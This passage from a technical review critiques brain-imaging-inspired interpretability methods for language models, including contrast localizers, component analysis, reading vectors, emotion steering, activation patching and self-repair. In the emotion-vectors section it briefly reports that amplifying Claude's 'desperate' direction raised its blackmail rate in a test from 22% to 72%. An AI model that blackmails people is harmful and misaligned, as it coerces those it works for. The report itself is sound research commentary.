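The same study tried two more localizers from neuroscience. The one for demanding reasoning compared hard with easy arithmetic. The one for social reasoning compared ten stories in which a character holds a false belief with ten in which a photograph, map or sign is out of date. Ablating the selected units had the expected effect in only three of ten models for demanding reasoning and four of ten for social reasoning.

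A follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi et al., 2025), was more discouraging. It tested 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, with 3 to 90 billion parameters, and compared ablating the top 1% of units with ablating random units or the least activated ones. Ablating the top units did not reduce performance significantly more than the controls did, and on a mathematics benchmark, ablating the least activated units reduced it the most. Ablating units from the arithmetic localizer even impaired social reasoning more than ablating units from the social localizer.

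Two features of the design may explain part of this. If the team ranked the "least activated" units by the same contrast, those units respond most to easy arithmetic, and a mathematics benchmark may well need them. Ten stories per condition are also very few for ranking 100,000 or more units. They are enough for a brain scan, where each voxel averages over thousands of neurons, but each unit in a model is measured individually.

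Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, kept the paired inputs but replaced the t-test. They wrote pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each MLP neuron they then estimated how much the difference contributes to the answer:

effect ≈ (activation on one problem − activation on the other) × gradient

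The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference between the two answers changes with the neuron's activation. A neuron that moves from 2 to 12 with a gradient of 0 has an estimated effect of 0, while one that moves from 2 to 3 with a gradient of 0.5 has an estimated effect of 0.5. A t-test on the activations would probably rank the first neuron higher.

The team applied this to 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. They then ablated the neurons for one task and measured accuracy on all the others.

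| Domain of the ablated neurons | Accuracy drop on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is much better evidence of specialisation than a comparison with random units, because each set of neurons serves as a control for the others. In the small GPT-2, which cannot do the reasoning tasks, language separated from the rest, but the kinds of reasoning did not separate from one another. The better result in larger models is probably because Han and colleagues selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer instead of by how differently they responded. Model size alone does not explain it, since Jamaa and colleagues also tested large models.

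### Networks without a contrast

Brain researchers also look for networks without comparing tasks, by finding regions whose activity rises and falls together. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, borrowed the standard tool for this, independent component analysis. It treats the recordings as a mixture:

X = AS

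X holds the recorded signals, S holds a smaller number of hidden signals that are as independent of one another as possible, and A gives the weight of each hidden signal in each recording. The algorithm estimates A and S from X, much as one might separate several voices recorded by several microphones. Units with large weights for the same hidden signal form a network.

The team applied this to the MLP outputs of GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B while the models processed news, encyclopedia entries, mathematics and code. They extracted ten template networks from 100 texts of each kind, then looked for matching networks in each of 100 more texts. Two networks matched if they shared more than 20% of their combined units. The published counts add up to 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen and 19 in ChatGLM, the largest of the three. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their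 functions more finely, so ten components are too few. The counts are equally consistent with the method failing to find stable networks in larger models.

Removing ten networks that covered less than 2% of GPT-2's 9,216 MLP outputs reduced its accuracy on a sentiment test from 91.6% to 54.4%, whereas removing a random 15% left it at 90.8%. GPT-2 also regained its full score with only 1,357 outputs in place and the rest masked. In Qwen, ablation reduced accuracy from 84.4% to zero. Guessing between positive and negative would score about 50%, so Qwen was no longer giving usable answers. The networks probably contained units that Qwen needs to produce any coherent text, perhaps including those behind its massive activations. The networks are therefore important, but the result gives little evidence about their function.

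*LLM-MRI Python module* (Costa, Figenio and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package that reduces each layer's activations to a two-dimensional grid and colours the cells that respond to each category of document. The paper's example compares fake with true news. The package also draws a graph that links regions in neighbouring layers, with each link weighted by the number of documents that activate both regions. It has no significance test or ablation, so its pictures are best for suggesting hypotheses.

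Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2025), in *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, adapt the connectome, a map of which brain regions are active together, to neural networks. They feed many inputs to a network and use the absolute value of the correlation between each pair of neurons as the strength of their connection. Analysts usually discard connections below some cut-off, and the choice can change the result, so the method instead tracks how the graph breaks up as the cut-off rises. The paper describes the method for simple feedforward networks, with handwritten digits as an example. Applying it to the 131,072 units in Llama 3 8B would require about 8.6 billion correlations. Correlated neurons also don't necessarily affect each other, since both may respond to the same input.

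### Whether the same units come up again

If a contrast finds a real property of the model, it should select mostly the same units when repeated with new inputs. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested this on 67 points of English grammar in seven models. For each point they had 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They selected the top 1% of residual stream units separately from each half of the pairs and compared the two lists.

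The lists overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the grammar point. When the team split grammatical sentences into two arbitrary groups and ran the same procedure, the overlap was 1.03%. This control was needed because the procedure might have selected units with unusually large or variable activations whatever sentences it compared. Different types of agreement, such as "the key is" and "these keys", shared more units with one another than with other points of grammar.

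Ablating the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.61 points on average, against 1.68 for random units, but the drop ranged from 0.76 in one model to 20.91 in another. The drop was no larger for grammar points whose units replicated better. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared the absolute values of activations, so their method would miss a unit that is at −5 for grammatical sentences and +5 for ungrammatical ones.

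*I ran an fMRI on LLMs*, jskim's unreviewed write-up of a personal project from June 2026, reached the opposite result for word meanings. It covers Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-4-12B. The units ranked most selective for categories such as animals overlapped by only 0.00 to 0.05 between two random halves of the stimuli. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the units, identified which of ten categories an input belonged to with a score of 0.97 in Gemma-2 and 0.80 in Qwen. Removing the 20 most selective units changed almost nothing, but removing a single direction from the activations greatly reduced how accurately categories could be decoded.

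These results are compatible if many units each carry a little of the signal. Suppose each of 400 units responds more to animals by a tenth of the standard deviation of its noise. Any single unit would barely distinguish the two groups. But if the noise is independent, the sum of all 400 has a signal of 400 × 0.1 = 40 against noise of √400 = 20, a difference of two standard deviations. A classifier with its threshold halfway between the two groups' means would be right about 84% of the time.

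The same reasoning explains the poor overlap. According to jskim, each category direction spreads over about 2,000 of the 3,584 units in a layer. If those units were equally informative, noise would determine which 20 ranked highest, and two independent top-20 lists would share about 1% of their members.

However, the ablation comparison is uneven, since removing 20 units changes under 1% of the vector and removing a direction changes most of it. The project's general conclusion, that a concept is a direction rather than a region, is also stronger than its data support. Grammar units replicate well, and Han and colleagues found small sets of neurons that matter for particular kinds of task.

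### Linear Artificial Tomography

Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), the scanning method from *Representation Engineering*, looks for directions from the start. For a concept such as truthfulness, the researcher records an activation vector h at a chosen layer for each of many texts that vary in truthfulness. The remaining steps turn these vectors into a score:

1. The program pairs up the texts and subtracts one vector from the other in each pair, which removes whatever the two have in common.
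2. Principal component analysis finds the direction v along which these differences vary most, called the reading vector.
3. The score of a new text is the dot product h · v.

For example, suppose a model has two units and the three differences are (2, 1), (−4, −2) and (6, 3). All three lie on one line, so the reading vector is the length-1 vector along it, (0.89, 0.45). A text with activations (3, 2) scores about 3.6, and one with (1, 1) scores about 1.3. Principal component analysis ignores the sign of a difference, so the method works without labels for which text in each pair is more truthful. Ignoring the sign also leaves it unclear which end of the line means "truthful", so the researcher needs a few labelled examples to settle that.

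For behaviours such as honesty, the two prompts in a pair set the same task with opposite instructions, for example to answer honestly or dishonestly. The recording then covers the answer tokens as well as the last token of the prompt.

The method also has the same central weakness as a brain fMRI contrast, because it finds whatever varies most between the stimuli. If the truthful texts are also shorter or more formal, the reading vector may pick up length or style. *Representation Engineering* therefore recommends following the reading with interventions, such as adding the vector to the activations to see whether behaviour changes, or removing it to see whether performance suffers.

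### Emotion vectors

Jeong, who developed Neural MRI, used a related method in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) to test whether models with 100 million to 10 billion parameters have emotion directions. The study built on work by Anthropic, which had identified 171 such directions in its model Claude. Strengthening Claude's "desperate" direction raised its rate of blackmail in a test from 22% to 72%. Jeong uses "emotion" to mean a pattern that influences emotional language, without claiming that the models feel anything.

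Each emotion vector is a difference of means, which Jeong then scales to length 1:

v(emotion) = mean activation for the emotion − mean activation for neutral text

Jeong compared two ways of collecting activations for 20 emotions. In the generation method, the model writes ten stories per emotion, and the program records the activations halfway through each story. In the comprehension method, the model reads three prepared passages per emotion, and the program records the activations at the last token. Jeong measured quality by the average cosine similarity between the 20 emotion vectors, where a lower value means better separation. Generation did better in all seven comparisons. In SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters), the average was 0.357 for generation and 0.665 for comprehension.

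The paper reports an effect size of −107.5 for this difference, measured only on SmolLM2, but this number can't be interpreted like an ordinary effect size. Jeong recomputed the average similarity several times, leaving out one story or passage each time, and divided the difference between the methods by the spread of these results. Any two of the generation results share eight of their nine stories, so they hardly differ, and dividing by such a small spread gives a huge number. The reported p-value of 0.007 is the smallest that this test can give with ten results for one method and three for the other. The two methods clearly differ on this model, but neither number helps to judge how general the difference is.

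Low similarity is also weak evidence of quality. A lower score could mean that the generation method captures emotions more sharply, or that it adds more noise. Vectors of pure noise in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so they would score close to zero, better than any of the models.

The choice of control condition also affected the results. No model gave opposite emotions a negative similarity, and the lowest similarity between happy and sad was 0.322. Jeong suggests that small models may not organise emotions along a scale from positive to negative, but subtracting neutral text could produce the same result. Suppose that, relative to neutral text, happy stories are at (3, 1) and sad stories at (3, −1), where the first number reflects emotional language in general. Their cosine similarity is 0.8, even though their second numbers are opposite. Subtracting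 the average of the two instead leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a similarity of −1.

The evidence that the vectors affect behaviour is better. Jeong added them to the residual stream while nine models wrote text, and an independent classifier detected the intended change in emotion in 37 of 40 cases. In GPT-2, doubling the strength of a "calm" vector from 0.01 to 0.02 reduced the classifier's probability of anger from 0.945 to 0.041. At higher strengths, Llama-3.2-3B's text became incoherent, and Qwen inserted Chinese words that fitted the emotion.

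### Shared geometry and method confounds

Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, then compared twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For this comparison, Jeong used only the comprehension method, added "neutral" as a 21st category, and subtracted the average over all categories instead of the neutral text. Vectors from different models have different numbers of dimensions and cannot be compared directly, so Jeong used representational similarity analysis, a method neuroscientists use to compare brains. Jeong tabulated how similar each of the 210 pairs of categories was in each model, then correlated the tables between models.

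For the instruction-tuned versions of five model families, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. Even Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, which behaved very differently when users pressed them to abandon correct answers, had a correlation of 0.81. The base version of the smallest model, Gemma-3 1B, correlated at only about 0.2 with everything else. Its activations all point in nearly the same direction, so Jeong treats its similarity scores as unreliable.

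Some of this agreement may come from the passages, since every model read the same ones. If the passages for "angry" and "hostile" share vocabulary, almost any model will place them close together. A comparison with untrained models, or with simple word counts, would show how much of the agreement arises without training.

Jeong's checks on the method are probably the more important part of the study. They show how much one model's table of similarities changes when the researcher extracts the vectors differently. A correlation of 1 would mean the change made no difference.

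| What changed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading passages instead of writing stories, both with 16-bit numbers | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Eight settings within the story-writing method | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit numbers, with the same story-writing method | 0.215 | 0.527 |
| Reading at 16 bits instead of writing at 8 bits | 0.409 | 0.325 |

The eight settings include the number of stories, the layer, the position of the recorded token and the baseline to subtract. A paper might not report several of them, yet changing them together produced almost unrelated results. Storing the model's numbers in 8 bits to save memory, as Jeong had done for the two largest models in the first study, also changed the results considerably. The choice of software made practically no difference to the vectors on the one model that Jeong tested with both TransformerLens and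 a direct reading of the activations.

The paper is inconsistent about the second row. In the text, the story-writing run with the original settings is the same 8-bit run as in the third row, but the chart labels it as 16-bit. Only the chart's label fits the numbers, since a single run could not have given both 0.019 and 0.215 against the same comparison.

In the Mistral column, changing both the method and the precision gave a higher correlation than changing either one alone. This would not happen if each change moved the result further from the original, so at least one of the Mistral measurements is probably very noisy. The similarity between model families holds for one fixed way of extracting the vectors. Another extraction method might give results that agree just as well across models but map the emotions differently.

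## Causal tracing: the DTI mode

Neural MRI's DTI mode applies activation patching, also known as causal tracing, and does not compute a diffusion tensor. Interpretability researchers had used this technique for several years before Jeong labeled it DTI.

Causal tracing measures states by intervening on them, whereas most of the contrast studies found candidate units by observation and intervened afterwards. Jeong describes the result as a heatmap of layers by tokens, much like the activation map, except that a bright cell marks a state that affects the output rather than a large activation. What counts as an effect depends on what the program replaces the state with and how it scores the outcome.

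### Three runs and a recovery score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure as three runs. With Jeong's prompt they would be:

1. **Clean run.** The model processes "The capital of France is", and the program saves its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** The model processes an altered prompt, such as "The capital of Poland is".
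3. **Patched run.** The model processes the Poland prompt again, but the program overwrites one component's output with the value saved from the France run.

The program repeats the third run for every component. If the model's prediction moves back towards "Paris" when one MLP's output comes from the France run, that output carried information that distinguishes France from Poland.

To put a number on this, researchers often use the logit difference, LD, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Warsaw". The recovery score is the part of the gap that the patch closes:

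recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose LD is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2.49 in the patched run. The gap is 5, the patch closes 3.49 of it, and the score is 0.698. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. A patch that strengthens the preference for "Warsaw" scores below 0, and one that raises LD above its clean value scores above 1. The score is unreliable when the clean and corrupted LDs are close. With a gap of 0.2, for example, a shift of only 0.1 scores 0.5.

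Jeong reports recovery scores without giving a formula or naming the target token. The target matters for Gemma-2-2B because the base model's most likely next word after "The capital of France is" was "a", not "Paris". If the software used the model's top prediction as the target, the scores would measure the recovery of "a", which could also follow "The capital of Poland is". Jeong interprets the scores as evidence about knowledge of countries, which makes sense only if the target was "Paris".

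### Necessary and sufficient states

Copying clean states into a corrupted run is called denoising, and copying corrupted states into a clean run is called noising. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two are not symmetric. Denoising tests whether a state is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while noising tests whether the state is necessary to maintain it.

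Suppose a behaviour depends on two components, A and B. The two methods give opposite results depending on how A and B combine.

| How the behaviour arises | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both A and B | No recovery, because B is still corrupted | The behaviour breaks |
| Either A or B is enough | Full recovery | Nothing breaks, because B is still clean |

Denoising one component at a time therefore misses parts that only work together, and noising misses parts that have a substitute.

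In the method section, Jeong describes noising, in which the engine replaces clean activations with noise-injected versions and records the change in the probability of the correct token. But the case studies report recovery scores, which are a denoising measure. The project's page, *Neural MRI Scanner*, lists causal tracing with clean and corrupted prompts as a feature separate from the DTI scan, so the software probably does both noising and denoising. Jeong uses the traces to confirm the DTI scan results, but the two can disagree because they test different properties.

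Even with a perfect recovery score, other components might be able to produce the answer equally well, as in the refusal example from Joshi and colleagues.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows that, in a simplified single-block model, the effect of patching a component depends on how much its activation differs between the two prompts, whereas the effect of removing it depends on the activation itself. Suppose a component adds 10 to the score for "Paris" on the France prompt and 9 on the Poland prompt. Patching it changes the score by 1, but removing it lowers the score by 10. A component that makes the same large contribution on every prompt therefore has a large effect when removed and almost none when patched. Massive activations are probably an example.

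### Zeroing, doubling and averaging

Neural MRI can also disturb a component without a second prompt. It offers three perturbations, all applied to the clean run:

- **Zero** sets the component's output to a vector of zeros.
- **Amplify** doubles the output.
- **Ablate** replaces the output with its mean.

Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero has no special meaning for an activation, so zeroing a component's output may not remove it cleanly. If the output is always far from zero, zeroing it gives later layers inputs that never arose in training. Heimersheim and Nanda consider replacing the output with its mean slightly more principled, since this removes what is specific to the prompt and keeps what is typical.

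Jeong does not specify which inputs the mean covers, and this could matter a great deal. Suppose the program averages an MLP's output over the five tokens of a single prompt, and the output has a norm of about 1,000 on the first token and 10 on each of the others. The mean would have a norm of about 200, so the program would insert a vector about 20 times too large at each of the other tokens.

Doubling a component's output tests whether the model is sensitive to its size. If a component adds 0.8 to a logit and nothing else responds, zeroing it subtracts 0.8 and doubling it adds another 0.8. If the two effects are not equal and opposite, either later components or the normalisation must have responded. Comparing the two effects is therefore a quick check on whether a single perturbation measures the component's own contribution.

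### The two traces of Gemma

Jeong ran two causal traces on Gemma-2-2B. In the first, the corrupted prompt replaced "France" with "Poland". Three late MLPs had the highest recovery scores, with 0.698 for blocks.18.mlp, 0.488 for blocks.19.mlp and 0.767 for blocks.22.mlp. In the second, Jeong replaced the meaningful words with noise, and the early layers (blocks 0 to 5) became critical. The middle layers mattered little in either trace. Jeong concludes that Gemma works in two phases, with early layers encoding linguistic structure and late layers encoding facts.

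The three scores in the first trace add up to 1.95, so they cannot be shares of a single total. Each comes from a separate run. When the program patches block 18, the cleaner output changes the input to blocks 19 and 22, and their improved outputs count towards block 18's score. If block 18 only passed information to block 22, and block 22 passed it on to the output, both could score close to 1.

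Adding up single-layer scores can also underestimate the layers' joint effect. When Zhang and Nanda restored windows of three, five and ten neighbouring MLPs in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the peak of the summed single-layer scores, perhaps because several layers together did something that none could do alone. Patching Gemma's three MLPs together would show how much their contributions overlap.

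A high score in a late layer is also weak evidence that the layer stores the fact. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron detects the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean output already reflects the head's work. Denoising the head alone does not, because the neuron also depends on "Peace". Similarly, the output of blocks.22.mlp on the France prompt reflects everything Gemma computed in blocks 0 to 21. Its score of 0.767 shows that restoring this output moves the model most of the way back, but the model could have looked up the country much earlier.

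The first trace also could not have found general language processing. The two prompts differ in a single word, so whatever the model does identically for both cancels out. This is the advantage of a well-matched pair, but it also means the early layers' low scores do not show that those layers are unimportant for the question.

The second trace has the opposite weakness, because the corruption destroys the country, the relation and the sentence. Restoring one late component may not help if the components after it still receive garbled input. Restoring an early component repairs the input of many later ones, so the early layers might score highly even if they have no special role in grammar. Zhang and Nanda note a related effect in GPT-2, where the first MLP has a large influence on the output whatever the task.

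Jeong's two-phase account is plausible, but it rests on one clean prompt and two corruptions. Each corruption changed other things along with linguistic structure, and neither trace separates their effects.

### How the corruption changes the map

A trace locates the difference between its two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt amounts to a choice of question. For example:

| Corrupted prompt | What it changes | What a high score locates |
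|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Poland is" | The country | Processing that distinguishes France from Poland |
| "The currency of France is" | The fact requested | Processing that distinguishes capitals from currencies |
| Random words | Almost everything | Any processing the answer depends on |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring a model, and a wide range of changes for confirming a hypothesis.

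Corrupting a prompt with random noise is riskier than changing its words. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapping key words on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. Adding Gaussian noise to the vectors of the key tokens produced a clear peak in the MLPs around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from swapping the words. Someone who used only noise would have been more confident that facts are stored in the middle layers.

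They found a likely reason in a different task, in which GPT-2 small must complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". A few attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. On normal sentences, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise, they split their attention between the right name (0.26) and the wrong one (0.21), which suggests that the noise disrupted the heads themselves as well as removing information. Restoring the earlier heads that steer the name movers brought the logit difference back to 1.04 when the names had been swapped, but only to 0.49 when noise had been added.

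Jeong's France–Poland trace uses the safer kind of corruption. The noise injection in Jeong's method section puts the model in states it would never reach on ordinary text, and the garbled prompt probably does too.

### How the metric changes the map

The metric in Jeong's method section is the probability of the correct token, whereas Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, as do Zhang and Nanda. Components add to logits, and how much an addition changes the probability depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 1% to about 7%, or from 30% to about 76%. Two components that add the same amount to a logit can therefore look very different on a probability map.

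Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. If corruption has already reduced the probability of the right answer to 0.03, a patch can lower it by at most 0.03. For this reason, when Zhang and Nanda used probability in the task with the two names, they detected only one of two heads known to lower the score of the correct name. They detected both when they used the logit difference.

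The metric also changes which token positions seem important. With swapped words, Zhang and Nanda found that the last subject token had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

The logit difference can also give a misleading recovery score. Suppose it is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. A patch that leaves the model with no preference between "Paris" and "Warsaw" brings the difference to 0 and the recovery score to 0.5, but the model hasn't half recovered "Paris" in any useful sense. A patch that merely wiped out all information about the country could produce the same score. Gemma's 0.488 for blocks.19.mlp might be a case of this, and checking the logits of "Paris" and "Warsaw" separately would settle it.

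### Self-repair

Ablating a component can understate its contribution, because later parts of the model respond to the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer they compared two measures:

- The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed.
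- The total effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output with one from another prompt and let the later layers react.

In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation also deprives later layers of information. Ablating attention layer 18, for example, made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers these reactions restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that directly adds 1.0 would seem to add only about 0.3.

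Some researchers had suspected that models learn this from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues ruled that out, at least for this model, because its developers had trained it without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for individual attention heads on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. They define it as:

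self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit and ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, in which case ablating the head improved the prediction.

Part of the effect comes from normalisation and involves no other component taking over. The model divides the final residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the factor falls to a smaller value S′ and all the remaining contributions grow:

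change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

For example, suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation offsets 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Zero ablation is especially prone to this problem. In one head of a small model, it raised S/S′ above 1 on every token they examined, compared with about 91% of tokens when they substituted the head's output from other text.

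Much of the rest comes from a small number of MLP neurons. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last layer offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. Different neurons do this on different prompts, so a correction derived from one prompt may not work on another.

Two explanations of self-repair have different consequences for a scan. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.3. A backup component that was inactive before the ablation may have supplied the other 0.7, in which case the head really does contribute 1.0 and the ablation understates its contribution. Alternatively, a later component may already have been subtracting 0.7 in response to the head's output, and stopped when the head was removed. In that case, the head's net contribution was 0.3 all along, and the ablation measures it correctly.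 *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues for the second explanation. In the task with the two names, it traces the subtraction to counterweights that already operate in the model before any ablation.

Backups seem to exist as well. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for them in GPT-2 small by removing the three main name movers and measuring how much this increases the damage from removing each other head. Earlier research had found eight backup heads for this task. Ranking heads by ordinary ablation barely separated these eight from the rest, scoring 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by the increase in damage scored 0.94.

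Neural MRI perturbs one component at a time, so it cannot distinguish a component that does nothing from one that has a good substitute. Substitution could be one reason why Jeong found that none of 30 perturbations changed Gemma's top prediction. It could also explain how Gemma can be this robust and still have high recovery scores, because a component with a substitute can be sufficient without being necessary.

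### "Critical pathways" without a threshold

Jeong reports that only 9% of Gemma's components lie on the "critical path", and counts two critical pathways in Gemma, four in Qwen and six in Llama. Jeong does not state how important a component must be to count as critical. If five components had importance scores of 0.95, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10, a threshold of 0.5 would make two of them critical, and a threshold of 0.25 would make four critical.

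It is also unclear how the two Gemma figures relate. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, each with one attention and one MLP component, and 9% of these 52 components would be four or five, not two. A pathway may contain several components, or the two analyses may have used different thresholds.

Without a threshold, it is unclear what a low count of critical components means. Jeong takes Gemma's low count as a sign of "efficient, distributed information routing", and the count could be low because the effect is spread so evenly that hardly any component stands out. But it could also be low because a handful of components account for nearly all of the effect. Publishing the full list of scores would distinguish the two cases.

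### From places to connections

The word "pathway" also implies connections between places in the model, which the map does not show. Brain tractography joins voxels into lines, but the DTI mode scores each place separately. If blocks 18 and 22 are both bright, block 22 may be using block 18's output, or the two may be contributing to the answer independently, and the map would look the same in both cases.

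Studying a model's weights is a closer match to tractography, since the weights determine how strongly one component can respond to what another writes. A diagram of the connections alone would not help much, because the residual stream lets every component read the output of every earlier one. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* cites several methods that study the weights. Like brain DTI, they map which interactions are possible, not which ones occur on a given input, and they need no prompt.

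Path patching tests the connections that a particular prompt uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes it as an extension of activation patching from components to the links between them. To test whether block 18 informs block 22, the program would replace block 18's output only in the input to block 22, and every other component would still receive the original. If this changes the final answer, the link matters.

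Heimersheim and Nanda describe two cases that path patching can distinguish and ordinary patching cannot. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads A's output and boosts or cancels part of it. Path patching can tell them apart because only the second has a direct link from A to the output. However, it requires more runs. Gemma's 52 components form 1,326 pairs, so researchers usually patch whole components first and then test the links between the important ones.

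Attribution graphs show many such links at once. The researcher replaces each MLP with a substitute network whose units, called features, are rarely active and often have a recognisable meaning. Holding the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for one prompt makes the influence of each feature on later ones a simple sum that the program can calculate directly. The graph's arrows run from the input tokens through the features to the predicted word. Researchers have drawn such graphs for Gemma-2-2B, the model in Jeong's two traces.

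These graphs describe the substitute networks, which only approximate the model, and each graph applies to a single prompt. Because the method holds the attention weights fixed, a graph can show that a head carried information from "France" to the last token, but not why the head attended to "France". In 2026 Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, announced a version that also traces attention.

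## Diffusion tensors computed on hidden states

DONALD-D, a Python package that Thomas Fabian presented in January 2026, computes an actual tensor, unlike Neural MRI's DTI mode. It draws a model's hidden states, the vectors for each token after each layer, as a grid of small ellipsoids, with one row per layer and one column per token. Fabian wants to show how a model represents a whole sentence, since most plots of word vectors show isolated words. Fabian also proposes using the maps to find layers that contribute little and could be removed.

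### From hidden states to ellipsoids

The calculation has five steps:

1. For each layer l and token t, the program averages all the hidden units. In a version of GPT-2 with 24 layers, this turns 1,024 numbers into one, m(l, t).
2. It rescales each layer so that the averages run from 0 to 1 across the tokens: M(l, t) = (m(l, t) − min) / (max − min), where the minimum and maximum are those of layer l.
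3. Around each cell, it measures how much M changes from token to token (dₜ) and from layer to layer (dₗ).
4. It arranges the products of these two changes in a 2 by 2 matrix, the structure tensor, and averages the matrix over neighbouring cells.
5. It calculates the eigenvectors and eigenvalues (λ₁ and λ₂, with λ₁ the larger), which give the axes of the ellipsoid.

Before averaging, the structure tensor of a cell is:

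| | Tokens | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | dₜ² | dₜ · dₗ |
| Layers | dₜ · dₗ | dₗ² |

Two summary numbers follow. Anisotropy measures how elongated the ellipsoid is:

A = (λ₁ − λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂)

Utilisation is the share of the change that runs along the tokens rather than across the layers. For a single cell without averaging, it is:

U = dₜ² / (dₜ² + dₗ²)

Fabian interprets change along the tokens as information flowing between them, and a layer's utilisation summarises this share over the whole text.

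If a cell has dₜ = 0.4 and dₗ = 0.1, its matrix has 0.16 and 0.01 on the diagonal and 0.04 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 0.17 and 0. This gives A = 1 and U = 0.16/0.17 = 0.94, which looks like a strong flow from token to token. Averaging this matrix with that of a neighbour whose changes are reversed (dₜ = 0.1, dₗ = 0.4) makes both diagonal entries 0.085. The eigenvalues become 0.125 and 0.045, so A falls to 0.47 and U to 0.5.

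A tensor from a single pair of changes always has one eigenvalue of zero, so A is 1 whatever the changes are. The first result for A therefore gives no information about the model. Lower values arise only from the averaging, so the size of the averaging window partly determines the shape of every ellipsoid.

Tissue researchers have a physical basis for choosing this size. *VERDICT MRI validation in fresh and fixed prostate specimens using patient‐specific moulds*, which applies the same anisotropy formula to microscope images, reports a window about 15 micrometres wide, close to the distance a water molecule should diffuse during the matching MRI scan. Tokens and layers have no comparable scale.

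### Structure tensors and diffusion tensors

The structure tensor comes from image analysis, where it summarises how brightness changes around a point. Budde and Annese (2013), in *Quantification of anisotropy and fiber orientation in human brain histological sections*, applied it to slices of human brain to map fibres in finer detail than diffusion scans allow. But it measures something different from the diffusion tensor, and the long axes of the two tensors are at right angles.

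Water diffuses most easily along a fibre, so the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue of a diffusion tensor gives the fibre's direction. A structure tensor measures changes in brightness, which are smallest along a fibre, so its eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue gives the direction. *Integrating serial block-face SEM with voxel-based finite element analysis*, a 2026 study of human skin, uses the structure tensor this way to find the orientation of fibres.

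DONALD-D uses a structure tensor but takes the direction of flow from the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, as one would with a diffusion tensor. Under the rule for tissue images, the fibre in the cell with U = 0.94 would run up through the layers, nearly at a right angle to the flow that DONALD-D reports. Fabian can define flow as the axis of greatest change, but then the comparison with nerve fibres gives no reason to believe that anything flows along that axis.

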